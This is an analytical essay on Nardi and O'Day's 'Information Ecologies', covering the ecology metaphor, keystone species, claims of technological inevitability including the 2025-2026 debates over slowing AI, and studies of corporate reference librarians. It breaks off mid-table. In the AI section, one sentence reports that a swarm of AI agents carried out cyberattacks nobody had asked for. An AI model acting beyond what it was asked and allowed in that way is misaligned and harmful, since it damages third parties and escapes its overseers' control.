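# Nardi and O'Day's Information Ecologies: technological inevitability, librarians and software agents

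## The book and its idea of an information ecology

*Information Ecologies: Using Technology with Heart* (1999), by the anthropologist Bonnie Nardi and the computer scientist Vicki O'Day, is about how people take up new technology where they live and work. Nardi and O'Day call a setting such as a school, a library or a hospital an information ecology, and they treat its people, habits, values and machines as parts of one local system. They argue that the people in each setting can decide for themselves how to use technology there, and they object to the habit of calling technical change inevitable.

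In 1999 Nardi was a researcher at AT&T Labs. O'Day had left Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center and was a graduate student of anthropology at the University of California at Santa Cruz. Between them they had worked in the industrial laboratories of Hewlett-Packard, Apple and Xerox, and both had written software and studied the people who use it. They used ethnographic methods, observing people at their ordinary work over time in offices, libraries, schools and hospitals, and interviewing them there. In the second chapter, *Framing Conversations about Technology*, they explain that they worked this way because job descriptions and written procedures leave out much of what gets work done. In some engineering groups they studied, for example, engineers coached one another in computer-aided design software, though this was in nobody's job description.

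Nardi and O'Day called themselves "critical friends of technology". They wanted more good uses of it and had found some in their fieldwork, but they were troubled that people so often lost sight of the human decisions behind a machine. One of them once forgot to pay a credit card bill, and the bank disabled her card. She phoned to ask the bank to reactivate it quickly, expecting her twenty years as a good customer to help. Three customer service people in turn told her that she was dealing with a computer. Nardi and O'Day reply that she was also dealing, or should have been, with people who solve problems and make decisions.

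The word "heart" in the subtitle comes from Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*, which Nardi and O'Day retell in the opening chapter, *Rotwang the Inventor*. Rotwang builds a robot for the master of a great city and does not care what the master does with it. The film ends with the hope that the heart will mediate between the people who plan and the people who work. The next five chapters present concepts, and the rest of the book presents case studies: librarians in two companies, an online virtual world at an elementary school in Phoenix, office workers who help their colleagues with spreadsheets and design software, digital photography at a California high school, a monitoring system in a teaching hospital, and the Internet.

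### Tool, text, assistant, system

Nardi and O'Day thought that the words people choose for technology affect the questions they ask about it. In the 1999 book they examined three common descriptions of technology: as a tool, as a text and as a system. In *An Ecological Perspective on Digital Libraries*, O'Day and Nardi (2003) added a fourth, technology as an assistant.

Someone who thinks of a computer as a tool asks what it does, whether it saves time and whether it is easy to use. These are good questions, but they concern one person and one device and leave out the organization around them, including its politics.

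Social scientists sometimes describe technology as a text. Nardi and O'Day borrow the sociologist Bruno Latour's example of a traffic light, which drivers can read as a piece of the traffic code in physical form. Reading a technology this way shows who is telling whom to do what. Nardi and O'Day object that it leaves users rather passive, when users ought to be choosing which technologies they want. Describing technology as a text or as a tool also doesn't lead anyone to ask whether it fits the values of the people around it.

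Advertisers in particular like to present technology as an assistant, or agent. O'Day and Nardi's example is a search agent, a program that checks sources such as a daily newspaper and alerts its user when something matches their keywords. Describing technology this way leads people to ask whether the agent is reliable and who is responsible when it fails. This goes further than describing technology as a tool, but it still focuses on the one person the agent serves and leaves out everyone else in the same office.

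Nardi and O'Day took the metaphor of technology as a system most seriously. Tom Wilson (1999), who reviewed the book for *Information Research*, quotes them calling it "the richest, most troubling, and most mind-altering" perspective. Writers such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner had argued that social and technical arrangements grow together until nobody can step outside them. Cars and cheap fuel change where people shop, the shops change the neighborhood, and the neighborhood changes how its residents meet. Nardi and O'Day grant that this is probably right as an account of large historical change, but they find that it leaves out individuals with ideas and choices. People think of a tool as smaller than themselves and under their control, and of a system as far larger and out of control. Nardi and O'Day proposed the ecology as a unit in between, small enough for one person's objection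 to make a difference. They meant to use this metaphor alongside the others.

### A definition that includes values

Nardi and O'Day define an information ecology as "a system of people, practices, values, and technologies in a particular local environment". Ecology is ordinarily a field of study, but Yu (2000), in a review for *College & Research Libraries*, points out that here it means a unit or a community. A library is an information ecology, and so are a hospital intensive care unit and a branch of the copy-shop chain Kinko's, where customers ask one another where to find supplies and a computer expert sits near the rental machines.

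Nardi and O'Day considered the word "community" but rejected it because communities can be homogeneous and people tend to picture them as slow to change. They also wanted the urgency that the idea of ecological collapse conveys. Yu observed that most factories, families and offices in developed countries would fit the definition of an information ecology. That is a weakness if the term is meant to distinguish kinds of settings, but it matters less to Nardi and O'Day, who want every reader to be able to name a few ecologies of their own.

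Nardi and O'Day included values in their definition because they wanted people to argue about them before buying anything. They distinguish know-how questions, about what to buy, where to put it and how to connect it, from know-why questions, about whether to use a technology at all and for what purpose. In the preface to *Information Ecologies* they remark that busy, efficient people jump to the know-how questions because those are easier to answer. In 2003 they went further and blamed some major technology failures on people spending too little time clarifying their motives and checking that the rules for using a technology matched local values.

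They give no example at that point, but the hospital case in the 1999 book, which Zillner (2000) retells in a review for *Information Technology and Libraries*, would serve as one. Neurophysiologists advise surgeons during brain and nerve operations to protect the patient's neurological function. The hospital installed a system that sent instrument readings, along with full audio and video, out of the operating rooms, so that one neurophysiologist could follow several operations from a distance. The equipment did what its buyers wanted, but the surgeons and neurophysiologists had agreed on it without consulting the nurses or the anesthesiology staff, so nobody had put the know-why question to them. These staff found that colleagues at workstations around the hospital could now watch and tape them at work, and they felt they had lost their privacy.

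Asking such a question can also lead people to reject a use of technology. In a review for the *Journal of Political Ecology*, Halaska (2001) mentions a school in the book that decided not to email its newsletter because something would be lost in the new medium.

### The properties of an ecology

Nardi and O'Day list five properties that information ecologies share with biological ones. The first is that an ecology is a system, so a change in one part affects the others, and a change that does not fit the rest can disappear. For example, if a school sets new goals in mathematics but keeps the old tests, its teachers will keep teaching to those tests and the reform will fail.

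Diversity means that different people and tools fill different niches. In a library, one librarian looks after rare books, another tells stories to children, and another answers reference questions. The electronic catalog sits beside the paper and pencils people need to write down call numbers. Nardi and O'Day hold that an ecology needs this variety to survive change, and they contrast a rain forest with a hundred acres of soybeans. They rely too heavily on biology here. Norris and Suomela (2017), in *Information in the ecosystem*, a critical history of ecological metaphors in information science, note that ecologists' evidence on whether biodiversity makes ecosystems stable is split. Variety may still be good for a library, but the argument for it needs evidence from libraries.

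Nardi and O'Day use "coevolution" to mean that people and tools keep adjusting to each other, "always attempting and never quite achieving a perfect fit". When volunteers wired American schools for the Internet on NetDays in the 1990s, Nardi and O'Day warned the schools that they would have to keep deciding how to use the connection. Evolution also implies a past. A bank office has a history of changing tools and habits that a visitor can sense, along with many activities and people who depend on one another. Using a cash machine, by contrast, is a helpful but isolated service, which Nardi and O'Day consider too simple to be an ecology. They exclude the single transaction, but the machine itself, with the staff who fill and repair it, could presumably belong to the bank's ecology.

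Nardi and O'Day care most about an information ecology's locality. They take a phrase from *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, "a local habitation and a name", and apply it to technology. The same computer is a catalog in a library and a payroll machine in a small business because the people in each place have made it so. Its habitation is its place in a network of relationships, including who owns it, who maintains it and what it connects to. Nardi and O'Day think only participants can settle what a technology is and where it fits, and that doing so is a duty as well as an opportunity. Participants need not be physically close. In their 2003 chapter, O'Day and Nardi count an online community with stable membership as an ecology, and an engineering department too, but not a company of thousands, because people in an ecology know each other and their work interlocks.

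The remaining property is the presence of keystone species, by which Nardi and O'Day mean the people without whom a setting's technology would not work well. Most often these are mediators, who translate between disciplines or adapt a tool to local needs, frequently without official recognition. Farallon Computing, a Californian maker of network products, hired technical support workers with little or no computer experience, among them a former cocktail waitress and a former social worker, because they were better than highly technical people at helping others. The support manager explained that computing, unlike patience, was easy to teach. Nardi and O'Day conclude that Farallon had recognized a keystone species, the natural teacher. They also call librarians a keystone species in the library studies.

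### Keystone species in biology

The term goes back to the ecologist Robert Paine, who in 1966 described removing the predatory starfish *Pisaster ochraceus* from a rocky shore. The starfish preferred to eat mussels. Without it, the mussels took over the rock and crowded out barnacles, chitons and limpets. The number of species occupying space there fell from 18 to 9, according to Gillis, Thomsen and Tonkin (2025), in *Keystone Predation*.

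Ecologists later widened the idea beyond predators. Power, Tilman and colleagues (1996), in *Challenges in the Quest for Keystones*, with Paine among them, define a keystone species as one whose effect on its community is large, and disproportionately large relative to its abundance. They propose a measure, community importance:

CI = [(tN − tD) / tN] × (1 / p)

Here tN is a trait of the intact community, such as the number of species in it, tD is the same trait after the species has gone, and p is the species' proportional abundance beforehand, usually by biomass. A species whose effect matches its abundance scores 1 or −1. A keystone scores far above 1 or far below −1, and its total effect must also be big enough to reshape the community. Removing the starfish halved the species count, so if it had made up 2 percent of the biomass (an invented figure), it would score 0.5 / 0.02, or 25.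 A plant with 80 percent of the biomass cannot score above 1.25 on any trait that declines when the plant goes, because a trait cannot decline by more than 100 percent.

Nardi and O'Day's own biological example is a plant of this second sort. They write that marram grasses in the Indiana dunes send out roots up to twenty feet long, and that without them the sand would blow about in the winds off Lake Michigan. Michigan Sea Grant's *Assessing resilience of ecosystem engineering plants for Great Lakes sand dune restoration* (2026) likewise describes how the grass traps blowing sand with its leaves, anchors it with its roots and so makes a place where other plants can settle. But the grass is also abundant, and the Michigan Natural Features Inventory lists it as the dominant plant of the foredunes, the ridges nearest the water. Power and colleagues exclude trees, giant kelp and prairie grass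 from the keystone category because they are abundant. Building a habitat does not disqualify a species, since they include beavers, whose dams swamp whole forests and meadows.

Marram grass is closer to what ecologists call a foundation species, one that creates or maintains habitat for others. Gillis and colleagues define a foundation species as having influence in proportion to its abundance. Cusseddu, Ceccherelli and Bertness (2016), in *Hierarchical organization of a Sardinian sand dune plant community*, tested the idea on dunes with other plants. They killed the vegetation in one-meter plots and measured the sand for three years, and the foredune plots eroded. Usage varies, and in one summary the LTER Network, a group of long-term ecological research sites, describes foundation species as having more effect than their abundance would suggest, which brings the two terms closer.

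The slip does the book little harm, because its human examples fit the biological definition better than its example of grass does. A handful of patient support workers in a company, or one engineer who helps everybody else with the design software, is a small part of the whole with a large effect. But Nardi and O'Day lack Paine's kind of evidence. Power and colleagues consider removing a species the most convincing test of its importance. Nardi and O'Day watched mediators at work, which is good evidence that those people did a great deal but weaker evidence of what would happen without them. Coworkers or new tools might fill the gap, as one would expect from the book's own idea of coevolution.

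### What reviewers made of the metaphor

Most reviewers liked the book. Wilson thought it important and useful. In *Biological metaphors for information processes?*, Merholz (2001), a web designer, found the opening chapters weak and full of straw men but called the biological metaphor powerful because it did justice to the complexity of a workplace and the importance of the local. *A review and applications of information ecologies* (2000), in a journal of computer documentation, compared the approach to articulation theory, from rhetoric, because both encourage people to spell out alternatives and consequences before they choose. The review was less sure that the book's school projects would last elsewhere, or that the people who ran them would get enough reward.

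Zillner valued the metaphor because it forces people to discuss values, an awkward subject. He had also hoped for practical methods that a software developer could borrow from anthropologists, and was disappointed to find little beyond some advice on asking questions and paying attention. Halaska found the local focus useful but noticed that Nardi and O'Day never compare the five properties across their case studies. The criticism is fair and fairly serious, because without the comparison a reader cannot tell whether coevolution, for example, explains why the hospital's system caused trouble and the school's virtual world did not, or whether the terms are just labels for things the fieldwork would have found anyway. Halaska's larger complaint was that the book treats the ecologies as separate from politics.

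Norris and Suomela, the most skeptical, doubt that humans can be a keystone species at all, because most ecosystems would not collapse if humans left. That is true of forests, but Nardi and O'Day were writing about libraries and hospitals, and Norris and Suomela concede that information systems do need people. Their other objection is stronger. They quote the free-software advocate Richard Stallman, who advises against calling any human community an ecosystem because the word implies the absence of ethical judgment. Nobody asks whether an owl is right to eat a mouse. Norris and Suomela add that scholarly communities have hierarchies and politics, which a picture of species benefiting one another tends to hide. Nardi and O'Day partly avoid these problems because their definition includes values. But they had to add those values themselves, since nothing in a tide pool corresponds to a library's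 commitment to open access for all its clients. The feature that Zillner admired therefore owes little to biology.

Nardi and O'Day had already answered objections of this kind in the book, where they wrote that the ecology is a metaphor whose purpose is "to foster thought and discussion". In 2003 they applied it to digital libraries and produced a long list of questions, including who will help a user who is stuck, what will replace the slips of paper beside the catalog, and whether a medical database could be presented differently to a senior center and a law office. They then asked whether anyone would have raised these questions without the metaphor. They acknowledged that research laboratories were already working on some, such as how to link paper and electronic documents, but said they had seen little discussion of others, including the part that human librarians should play. This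 is a reasonable defense of the metaphor, but it does not support the claim that a particular group of people is indispensable, which is a prediction about what happens when they leave.

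## Claims of inevitability, from cloning to AI

Nardi and O'Day wanted people to discuss a technology before adopting it, and they thought what they called the rhetoric of inevitability kept such discussions from starting. This rhetoric presents a technical development as bound to happen, so that choice seems pointless. In a radio interview in September 2000, they called it disempowering because people come to believe that technology will arrive in whatever form big companies deliver it and that their own role is to adapt.

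### A forecast for 2047

Nardi and O'Day's main example is a chapter by Gordon Bell and Jim Gray of Microsoft in a 1997 book on the next fifty years of computing. Bell and Gray predicted that by 2047 all information about physical objects, including humans, buildings and organizations, would be online, and called this "both desirable and inevitable." Nardi and O'Day object that the passage puts people in the same category as buildings, which obscures what is owed to people in particular, such as privacy. They also object that Bell and Gray use their authority as engineers to tell readers how to feel about the future.

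The complaint about buildings is uncharitable, since anyone can list people among physical objects without denying them rights. The complaint about authority is better, because Bell and Gray's expertise covered only part of the question. They knew a great deal about what computers would be able to store and at what cost, which is relevant to how likely their forecast was, but they had no special knowledge of whether people would or should allow what they predicted.

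Far more information about people is online now than in 1997, and there are still 21 years to go. But the prediction was that "all" of it would be online, and legislators have since made exceptions. The European Union's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, gives people the right in certain circumstances to have companies erase their personal data.

### Cloning and recombinant DNA

In February 1997 newspapers reported that scientists in Scotland had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Harold Shapiro, who chaired President Clinton's National Bioethics Advisory Commission, considered whether to stop such research because it might make human cloning possible. "I don't think that's reasonable, or even possible," he said. Eric Juengst, a bioethicist at Case Western Reserve University, compared a ban on future research to putting a genie back in its bottle, and said that if the law forbade cloning,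 only outlaws would do it. Nardi and O'Day reply that by this logic we might as well throw away all our laws. They suspect that such talk protects scientists who do not want to think about how their work affects everyone else.

Nardi and O'Day are a little unfair to Shapiro, who was speaking about research. Someone can think the research is unstoppable and still want to ban its use to make a child. His commission took that view four months later in *Cloning Human Beings* (1997), which recommended a federal law against attempting to create a child by cloning. Congress did not pass one, but dozens of other countries have such laws.

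Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced evidence of a cloned baby. Clonaid, a company tied to the Raëlian religious movement, announced one in December 2002 but never offered proof. The science kept advancing, and in 2013 a team in Oregon derived stem cells from cloned human embryos. In 2018 researchers in Shanghai reported that they had cloned macaque monkeys. So Shapiro was right about the research, as were Nardi and O'Day not to treat the cloning of people as settled.

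It is harder to say how much of this was due to choice, because refusing human cloning meant giving up very little. Cloned animal pregnancies often fail, few people want a cloned child, and no company or army would gain much from one.

Nardi and O'Day's example of restraint is recombinant DNA research, in which scientists move DNA from one species to another. They report, citing a newspaper, that scientists declared a moratorium in 1973 because the public feared that mutant bacteria would escape from laboratories, and in 1974 urged the government to regulate the work. Strict guidelines followed, and the authorities later relaxed them.

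The actual sequence was slightly different. Biologists raised the alarm in 1973, and in July 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments. A conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with safety rules in February 1975, and federal guidelines came in 1976. The partial halt lasted less than a year, and a large biotechnology industry grew up afterward. This is good evidence that researchers can set the pace and conditions of their work, but not that a society can refuse a technology altogether. Human cloning is a better case for that.

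### What "inevitable" can mean

Nardi and O'Day argue that when experts call a development inevitable, people who believe them stop asking whether they want it, and so leave the decision to whoever is building it. Yet people design technologies and choose how to use them, and they have sometimes chosen to hold one back. Nardi and O'Day conclude that anyone who declares a development inevitable does so "by fiat", and that everyone else is entitled to ask again whether they want it.

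A speaker who calls a development inevitable may mean that it will probably happen, that it will happen whatever anyone chooses, or that it is good and nobody should resist it. A development X is probable if P(X) is high, but it is unavoidable only if P(X | c) is high for every course of action c that people could take.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5 percent chance that governments will ban some technology. The forecaster gives the technology a 90 percent chance of arriving without a ban and a 10 percent chance with one. The overall probability is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86 percent. In this invented example, the technology is very likely to arrive, but a ban would probably stop it.

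The book refutes the claim that choice never makes a difference by pointing to the restraint on DNA research. But one such case doesn't show that a particular technology is avoidable, and it doesn't refute a forecast that people will probably adopt one. Bell and Gray may have understood that people could refuse to put everything online, and simply expected that they wouldn't.

Nardi and O'Day show only that a development can be likely without being good. This is still worth showing, because people who hear "86 percent" as "certain, whatever you do" will not bother to campaign for the ban, and their inaction can make the forecast come true.

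### Technophiles, dystopians and a middle path

Nardi and O'Day call writers who welcome all new technology technophiles, and those who would turn away from it dystopians. Their example of a technophile is Nicholas Negroponte, then director of the MIT Media Lab, whose *Being Digital* (1995) is full of electronic butlers and tactful digital assistants. Their example of a dystopian is Clifford Stoll, an astronomer known for tracking down West German hackers who broke into a Berkeley laboratory's computers. In *Silicon Snake Oil* (1995), Stoll warned that people looking for community online would neglect their own neighborhoods and schools. The two disagreed about faxes, email, and whether schools should buy books or computers. According to Nardi and O'Day, they agreed on the crucial point that people who are not experts cannot control the design and use of technology.

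This criticism is fair to Negroponte, who compared being digital to a force of nature, but less fair to Stoll. Nardi and O'Day's evidence against Stoll is that he describes digital promises as snake oil, which people buy from a salesman rather than make themselves. But Stoll urges readers to walk away from the Internet, so he must assume that they can, though he doesn't offer them a way to change it.

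Nardi and O'Day propose using technology selectively, with the people in each setting deciding what to adopt and how. They note that engineers built the telephone, but its users worked out over many years how to answer it, take turns and avoid listening in on others. In the 2000 interview they said that a school also designs technology when it decides where to put its computers, who may use them and who will help.

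Nardi's example was a digital photography class at a San Jose high school. The teacher brought in computers to improve her art class, and the students came for the photography and learned about computers along the way. Nardi attributed the class's success to the teacher's knowing why she wanted the computers. One class cannot establish the cause, but it is a clear example of someone answering the know-why question first.

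### Whether local choices are enough

No single school or office can change the large systems that Ellul described. Nardi and O'Day concede part of this when they admit that cars "will continue to bedevil us", because cars depend on a broad infrastructure and are hard to adapt to one place. They both lived in a Silicon Valley suburb where the garage was the most prominent part of every house and the shops were a long walk away along busy roads. A family there could choose to walk, but would have to move to live in a town laid out for walking.

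Nardi and O'Day reply that Ellul and others are pessimistic partly because of their training. Sociologists and political scientists look at whole societies, where change does seem impossible, while anthropologists look at small groups and find people changing things. Nardi and O'Day also hope that others will copy what works in one place, but admit they "cannot say how far this will take us". Finally, they stretch the word "local" to mean a person's sphere of influence, so that a head of state has a local ecology just as a schoolchild does. This last reply weakens their position. If anything a person can influence counts as local, nobody can dispute that local action works, but the claim is no longer a reason to focus on a school or a library rather than a parliament.

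In February 1999, Nardi addressed a related worry in *Re: Information Ecologies*, a message to an academic mailing list. Critics such as Jerry Mander and Neil Postman held that information technology mostly helps the powerful, who use it more effectively. Nardi replied that slowing its spread would probably just make things easier for the powerful, and that it was better to give everyone access. Her example was the telephone, which 99 percent of American households had, thanks to "universal lifeline service". The telephone is a good example of wide access, but it counts against relying on local decisions, because lifeline service was public policy.

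One of the book's own success stories had a similar weakness. People at the Phoenix elementary school could shape their virtual world, Pueblo, but did not control its funding. Pueblo began as a grassroots effort on donated equipment and then received government grants. Teachers and researchers designed it together, and it followed the school's rules of behavior. By September 2000 it was no longer active. O'Day explained on the radio that some of the people behind it had changed jobs, and that when the grants ended, the teachers lost summer workshops and time off from teaching to work on it. She thought it might also have come to a natural end.

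Competition is a harder problem than infrastructure. Two companies might both prefer slowing down together to racing each other. But if each gains by racing while the other slows, both will race, and neither has been foolish or passive. The same can happen between states. Asking better questions inside each company won't solve this, because the companies need an agreement and a way to check that everyone keeps it. The book offers little help with this. Nardi and O'Day endorse political action on technology but set it aside as "not for everyone".

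Nardi later turned to these larger forces in *The Political Economy of Computing* (2015) and the book *Heteromation and Other Stories of Computing and Capitalism* (2017), both written with Hamid Ekbia of Indiana University. Heteromation is their word for arrangements in which people do work that a computer system needs, for little or no pay, while a company collects most of the value. Examples include workers who label images for a few cents each and social media users whose posts attract advertising. These people may have plenty of choice about how they use the system but very little say in who profits from it. This work is much closer to the politics that Halaska had found missing from the 1999 book.

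### Inevitability claims about AI

Neither Nardi nor O'Day appears to have published anything about language models or the companies that build them. Any application of their argument to current AI is therefore someone else's, and Nardi and O'Day might not agree with the results.

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay on understanding the inner workings of AI systems. He called the technology's progress "inexorable, driven by forces too powerful to stop", but said that people could change the order in which they built things, the applications they chose and how they introduced AI to society.

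Amodei was claiming that AI would be developed whatever anyone chose, but that how it would be used was still open. His position is more moderate than Negroponte's, and on use it is close to Nardi and O'Day's. But he qualified the claim about development in the same essay. He wrote that any slowdown would be essentially impossible if the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time, but that a country with a lead of a year or two could use some of that time for safety. Whether anyone could slow down therefore depended on a policy choice, which for Amodei was restricting chip exports to China.

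In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei described humanity as entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". He also rejected the belief that doom is inevitable as false and self-fulfilling, which is essentially the same objection that Nardi and O'Day make to predictions of progress. He wrote that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable", though he saw a way to slow it slightly. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei did not even discuss building the capacity to slow down in case it became necessary.

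Eight months later Amodei changed his position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that a swarm of AI agents, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He also proposed that governments then seek a global arrangement, but he did not propose halting training.

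Amodei also explained that he had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them in the extra time. This argument that a pause would have been useless differs from his 2025 claim that the forces driving AI were too powerful to stop.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed his essay on the day it appeared. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, had already said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. This describes the problem more usefully than calling progress inexorable, because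 it identifies what prevents a slowdown and what might make one possible.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, still argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, and he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to do so without waiting for the government. Amodei himself wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

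There is also little sign of a slowdown so far. In November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. By early December Amodei had published a second essay, in which he proposed a legal speed limit on AI's improvement of itself (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The leaders' change of mind shows that they now think a slowdown is possible, but only an actual slowdown would show that they are right.

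The METR estimate led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to shorten its predictions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". By this they mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They then urge the industry to pause or slow down substantially. In the notation above, they estimate P(X | c) for one course of action and recommend another. Nothing in the book is a reason to reject this kind of forecast, which people need when deciding what to do. But the post's subtitle, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, omits the condition, and someone who read only the subtitle would take it for an ordinary claim of inevitability.

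### Refusing a use and withdrawing a model

Even if companies cannot stop developing AI, other people can still decide not to use it. In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States did so. New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, 2026). These decisions disprove the claim that schools have to accept AI because it is coming anyway, although they did not slow the companies and students can still use chatbots at home.

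They are an awkward example of the middle path, however, because Nardi and O'Day wanted the people in each setting to decide. A district-wide rule against AI takes that decision away from a teacher who has a good use for it, and an order to adopt AI would do the same to a teacher who doesn't.

The other case concerns models already on sale. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*). The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. On July 1, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (Addington, 2026) reported that Fable 5 was returning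 to public use.

The order disproves the idea that nobody can withdraw an AI model once it is on the market, at least when the company runs it on its own computers. But Cody concludes from the reversal that such a restriction is hard to sustain while comparable models remain available elsewhere. The government may also have given way because of the added safeguards, so the episode does not show how long it could have kept the restriction in place. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats the order as part of what has become a licensing system in practice. If so, the government still has power over the release of models even though the order has ended. Anthropic's customers had no part in the decision, and those who had built the two models into their work had to manage without them until July.

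## Reference librarians at Hewlett-Packard and Apple

In the 1990s many people expected software to take over much of the work of reference librarians, who help people find information and often search on their behalf. Ronald Heckart, a university librarian, wrote in 1998 of a "general trend toward machine help". He thought large academic libraries were leading it and other libraries could not be far behind. Nardi and O'Day were doubtful. Each had studied reference librarians in a company and had seen them do much that no program of the time could do.

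O'Day studied Hewlett-Packard's corporate library and Nardi studied Apple's. Both interviewed librarians about how they worked. At Hewlett-Packard, O'Day also reviewed past searches with several of the library's clients and asked what they had done with the results. She and a colleague, Robin Jeffries, published on that library in 1993. O'Day and Nardi analyzed the two studies together in *Intelligent Agents: What We Learned at the Library* (1996), a paper in *Libri*, and again in the book's seventh chapter, *Librarians: A Keystone Species*. Each library had several librarians, but in their 2003 summary of the studies O'Day and Nardi do not give the dates of the fieldwork or say how many people they interviewed, so it is hard to tell how many interviews support any one finding.

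Nardi and O'Day were writing partly for designers of software agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In *Application and implications of agent technology for libraries* (1998), a sequel to the *Libri* paper, they explain that they had treated the librarians as "exemplary human agents". They cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's complaint that claims about intelligent agents were "vague, dreamy and unrealised". They wanted to make the discussion more precise by first examining what a good human agent does.

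### From request to results

Clients at either library could search alone or ask a librarian, and many did both. When a client asked for help, the librarian began with a reference interview, a short conversation to find out what the client needed. The librarian asked how recent the information had to be, how many items the client wanted, and whether they should be news stories, journal articles or company reports. These details greatly affected the size of the result, but clients seldom volunteered them.

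In the interview, librarians also learned how settled the request was. A client might say only, "I want to know about plastics." Sometimes the librarian could narrow this down by asking why the client wanted the information and what they would do with it. Other clients did not yet know enough to be specific and needed something to start with. They worked out what they wanted by reading the first results, and came back days or even months later with a better question. When librarians suspected a client would return, they often kept notes on the search.

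Next the librarian chose where to look among hundreds of databases and other sources, sometimes checking the terminology on paper before going online. At Hewlett-Packard one librarian specialized in business and another in technology and chemistry, while a third particularly enjoyed tracking citations and patents. During a search the librarians moved from one source to another, trying new terms they had picked up on the way. They also used what they knew of the client's work, preferences and existing knowledge of the topic. An engineer and a sales manager who both asked about midsized chip manufacturers, for example, might need different articles.

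Nardi also thought that the librarians' manner mattered. In her keynote at a Library of Congress institute in June 1998, she credited them with "tact, diplomacy, judgment and empathy" and said that clients had felt comfortable and cared for (Lamolinara and Grünke, 1998, *Reference Service in a Digital Age*). This is evidence that people liked the service, but she offered no evidence that the librarians' empathy also produced better search results.

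### Work that clients did not see

More than one client told O'Day and Nardi that they had simply given the librarian keywords to apply to different databases. This impression is understandable, since the reference interview felt like a brief chat and the librarian did the searching later, out of sight. The librarians also wanted to make things easy for their clients, which they regarded as part of good service.

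In *A Web on the Wind*, her introduction to a journal issue on invisible work, Nardi (1998) compared the librarians with telephone operators. The operators' employers thought the job was routine, although operators often had to work out what a caller needed. She warned that managers who reorganize a company tend to cut valuable work they do not know about. In the same issue, Kate Ehrlich and Debra Cash found much the same lack of recognition in their own studies of librarians and customer support staff, so it was not peculiar to Hewlett-Packard and Apple.

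Nardi and O'Day conclude that clients may think automated services can replace librarians because clients do not understand what librarians do. That is a good reason to distrust clients' opinions of how hard the work is, but a weaker reason to distrust their opinions of the results, since a client can tell whether an article was useful without knowing how the librarian found it.

Apple closed its library in the autumn of 1997. Anna Mancini, one of the librarians who lost their jobs, recalls the closure in *How the Apple Archive Ended Up at Stanford*. Apple's research engineers had started the library in 1981 by hiring a professional librarian. Steve Jobs, who had just returned to run the company, toured it and asked who used all the books and journals. The library's director answered that engineers used them for research, and Jobs replied, "They should know all that already." Moving boxes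 arrived several days later, and Apple laid off the entire library staff.

Nardi tells what is evidently the same story without naming Jobs. She adds that another executive thought the library only helped employees find clever quotes for their slides. She thinks the library closed partly because the librarians' work was invisible. The remarks support her, but Apple had also just had the largest quarterly loss in its history and had laid off a third of its workforce, so the library might have closed even if Jobs had understood what the librarians did. Some clients did appreciate them. According to Mancini, employees campaigned by email to save the library and left flowers outside its locked doors.

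The closure is also relevant to Nardi and O'Day's description of librarians as a keystone species. They reason that a library could not offer an adequate service without librarians to assemble the collection, arrange access to it and help people unobtrusively. Apple got rid of its librarians and its collection at the same time, so nobody could see how the library would have done with software instead of librarians. The company recovered, which suggests that librarians were not a keystone species for Apple as a whole, though Nardi and O'Day had claimed this only for a library.

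### One search, step by step

In *The Work of Information Mediators*, Laura Zick (2000) follows a typical request from start to finish and gives figures for it. Zick was a medical librarian in Indianapolis who took many of her ideas from Nardi and O'Day, but the example is her own and does not come from Hewlett-Packard or Apple.

A physician phones the library about a patient who is taking a herb for depression that he calls "St. something". The librarian asks whether the information is for him or for the patient, because a physician will want clinical journals and a patient will want plain language. He says it is for him and asks for articles from the last five years. She opens MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database of medical articles, and chooses the part covering 1996 to the present.

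| Search in MEDLINE | Articles |
|---|---|
| "herbs" and "depression" | 1 (irrelevant) |
| "alternative medicine" | 5,847 |
| "alternative medicine" and "herbs" | 10 |
| the botanical name of St. John's wort | 8 |
| "antidepressive agents" and "alternative medicine" | 19 |
| the same, in English and on humans only | 15 |
| the same, without three that did not apply | 12 |

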